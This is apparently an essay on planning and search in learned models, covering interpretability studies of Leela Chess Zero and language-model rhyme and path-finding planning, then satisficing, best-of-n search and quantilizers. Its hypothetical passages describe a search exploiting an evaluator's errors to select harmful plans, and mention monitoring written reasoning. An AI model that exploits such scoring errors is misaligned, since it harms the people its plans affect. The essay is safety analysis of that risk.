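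Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a learned optimiser whose objective differs harmlessly from the training reward. This conclusion goes further than the 2024 paper. Paths do compete, and their activity behaves somewhat like a value, but it is debatable whether that amounts to an explicit objective. Either way, the experiment with the two paths shows directly that the order in which plans are completed can determine which one is chosen.

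### Look-ahead in chess

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a separate search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), using puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not. They numbered the moves so that the player makes the first and third and the opponent makes the second.

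The researchers replaced the network's activity on one square of the board with its activity from a slightly altered position. Doing this on the square where the third move would land reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square averaged 0.55, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands. A probe also correctly identified the third move's landing square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

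In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found similar effects for the fifth move and weaker ones for the seventh, which seems to be near the network's limit. Cruz also found some evidence that the network compares different lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested. When a position had two good lines, disrupting the squares involved in one often made the network choose the other.

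Even successful look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the network's preferred move after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer preferred the correct move but the final output did not. Look-ahead still worked normally in these puzzles. In 68.3% of them, the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one, neither a check nor a capture. Steering the network's internal activity away from cautious play recovered the correct move in 71.7%.

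When the researchers gave the network the positions that would follow, it rated the one after the correct move higher in 97.0% of these puzzles. Learned habits of safe play had overridden both its look-ahead and its evaluation, so someone who knew the network's exact objective would still have predicted its move incorrectly.

### How far language models plan

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a language model as planning only if its representation of a future word causes it to write that word and also shapes the words leading up to it. Decoding the future word from the model's activity doesn't by itself prove planning. They cite a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Jack Lindsey and colleagues that found both effects in rhyming couplets. The model represented a rhyme such as "rabbit" in advance, and changing that representation changed both the rhyme and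 the wording before it.

Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The largest represents "accountant" early enough to choose "an" rather than "a" before it. When they replaced the model's representation of one rhyme with another in couplets, it produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with its ordinary success rate of about 60% at rhyming. But the words before the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did, so the model represented the rhyme in advance without choosing the earlier words to fit it.

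In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared three families of models. In the largest model of each family, a probe could detect the coming rhyme at the line break. Swapping the activity there had a substantial effect only in Gemma-3-27B, where it redirected the rhyme in up to 63% of samples. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B instead kept referring back to the last word of the first line. Probes alone would have suggested that all three models plan in the same way.

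Path-finding puzzles allow a more exact measurement of depth. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses graphs with several branches of equal length leading out from a centre. The model has to name the first point on the branch that ends at a given target. All the branches look alike near the centre, so a model can do better than guessing only by tracing the links.

| Model and conditions | Longest branch with better-than-chance results |
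|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on one branch length | 5 |
| Best fine-tuned models, trained on length 5 and tested on longer branches | 8 |
| GPT-5.4, given examples but no written reasoning | 7 |
| Models trained to write out their steps | At least 20 |

Models trained on branches of length 5 could handle lengths 6, 7 and 8, but training directly on those lengths failed, so the main difficulty was discovering the method. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned at least 15 steps when training mixed short and long problems. If deep planning generally has to be written out, people can monitor it by reading the model's reasoning, but path-finding on graphs is only one kind of planning.

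These experiments suggest that a language model can search much further when it writes out its reasoning than it can in a single pass. The plans it considers in writing are samples of its own text, so how often it proposes a plan is literally how often it writes that plan. The experiments don't identify a lasting objective in any language model.

### What a limited search returns

A search that can't examine every plan may stop at the first one that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Or it may examine a few candidates and take the best. Either way, it can't choose a plan it never generated, however high that plan would have scored.

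Suppose 1,000 plans tie for the highest score under M, and 10 of them are harmful. For a uniform choice among optimal options, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) calculates the probability of choosing a given kind as that kind's share of the options. Here, the probability of choosing a harmful plan is 10/1,000, or 1%.

Now suppose the search proposes plans at random, but proposes each harmful plan 50 times as often as each other plan. It takes the first tied plan it comes to. The probability of harm is

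(10 × 50) / (10 × 50 + 990 × 1) = 500/1,490 ≈ 34%

Both cases have the same objective and the same number of harmful plans. Lower-scoring plans that the search rejects don't affect the result. If the search instead goes through the plans in a fixed order, it returns the same plan every time, so the probability of harm is either 0 or 100%.

Harmful plans might come up more often because they are shorter or resemble familiar examples. Training with the plain policy gradient could also turn a modest initial preference for them into a ratio of 50 to 1.

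A small improvement to M helps a search that takes the best of ten proposals much more than it helps a satisficing search. If M scores the harmful plans slightly lower than the rest, the best-of-ten search returns a harmful plan only when all ten proposals are harmful, about once in 55,000 decisions. The satisficing search still returns one 34% of the time if the harmful plans remain good enough to accept.

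The full Leela engine is a working example of a search guided by proposals. The network gives each move a prior probability, and the search program spends more time on moves with a high prior or good predicted results. The engine plays the move it has examined most.

### Does stronger search find worse plans?

A common argument for caution about learned optimisers starts from the fact that M, like any evaluator, is wrong about some plans. The more plans a search examines, the more likely it is to find one that M overrates, much as maximising a reward model's score selects for the model's errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing from a heap of apples. If only one is rotten, a random choice is very likely safe, but optimising as hard as possible may leave only bad apples to choose from.

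The reply is that a search can exploit only the errors it comes across. An agent whose habits rarely lead it to propose harmful plans may never evaluate one. The table shows how well this protection works when M slightly overrates the 10 harmful plans and the search takes the best of n random proposals.

| Proposals examined | Harmful plans proposed 50 times less often | Equally often | 50 times more often |
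|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 1% | 34% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 10% | 98% |
| 100 | 2% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 18% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 87% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

With good habits and 100 proposals, the agent chooses a harmful plan only 2% of the time, even though every plan with the highest score is harmful. So the reply is right about short searches. But it becomes weaker as computation gets cheaper, because with 10,000 proposals the agent chooses a harmful plan 87% of the time.

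Real searches can also be more directed than random proposals. One that repeatedly modifies its best plan and keeps the changes that M prefers may reach a rare plan much sooner. The agent's habits also come from training, so they may not protect it in situations that training left out. Habits can override a search, as Leela's cautious habits did, but in those puzzles the search was right.

### Sampling from the top fraction

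Designers can choose a rule that limits the search. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one such rule, the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and is indifferent to causing a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution P over plans, such as the plans that people would come up with. It ranks them by score, keeps the best-scoring part that contains a fraction q of the probability, and samples from that part in proportion to P. If q is 0.1, it imitates the best tenth of what people would do. With Q(p) for the resulting probability of plan p,

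Q(p) ≤ P(p)/q

because discarding the rest of the distribution multiplies the probability of what remains by at most 1/q. Let c(p) be the harm from plan p, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(p) and adding up over all plans gives

expected harm under Q ≤ (expected harm under P)/q

If the base distribution causes a disaster once in 10,000 decisions and q is 0.01, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 100. This bound holds however wrong the scores are for harmful plans. If q is 0.0001, the bound allows a disaster in every decision, so it guarantees nothing.

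A search that takes the best of n proposals has a similar guarantee. A plan can be chosen only if it is proposed, so its chance of being chosen is at most n times its chance of being proposed in a single draw. Taking the best of 100 therefore makes expected harm at most 100 times that of a single proposal, the same bound as for a quantilizer with a q of 0.01. The policy's proposal habits limit the harm in this sense, but the limit is weak if a single proposal already has high expected harm.

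The forum post *when to use quantilization* notes that quantilizers give the best guaranteed result when whatever the designers left out of the reward can only make the outcome worse. It adds that the base distribution might be fairly safe, because a teacher may forget to penalise some failures but is less likely to overlook mistakes they often make themselves.

The guarantee is of little use if the base distribution is unsafe. Suppose P consists of the 1,000 tied plans, with each harmful plan 50 times as likely as each other plan. Every plan has the same score, so ranking cannot separate them. The quantilizer therefore samples in proportion to P and selects a harmful plan 34% of the time at every value of q. A uniform P would reduce this to 1%, but for most real tasks nobody knows how to list the plans so that a uniform choice among them would be safe.

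*Embedded Agency* also raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how designers would estimate its expected harm. Lowering q may keep improving results until the agent suddenly fails, so designers may be tempted to lower it too far. A quantilizer has no particular reason to build the same rule into any new agent it creates. The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. If an agent applies a q of 0.1 at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become up to ten billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

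### What ties can still predict

When a policy searches, the relevant set is the plans it can find and would accept. As with tied policies, the choice among them affects whether harm occurs only if the set contains both good and bad plans. But a longer search reaches more plans, so this set can change while M stays the same.

The training reward depends only on the combined result of the objective and the search. In Sokoban, a network that scored paths by length could earn about as much reward as one that takes the first path to connect, since short paths usually connect first. The difference appeared only when researchers gave the network partly built paths. An accurate description of a network's objective may therefore fail to predict its behaviour if the description leaves out how the network searches.

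Two policies can also nearly tie in training because they searched only briefly. Suppose both choose the plan they rate highest from ten proposals and rarely propose harmful plans, but only one overrates harmful plans. That policy acts harmfully in 0.2% of training decisions and the other almost never does, so their rewards may be nearly equal. If the developers later allow 10,000 proposals per decision, the first policy acts harmfully 87% of the time and the other still almost never does. Testing a model with much more search time than it had in training could reveal this difference before release.
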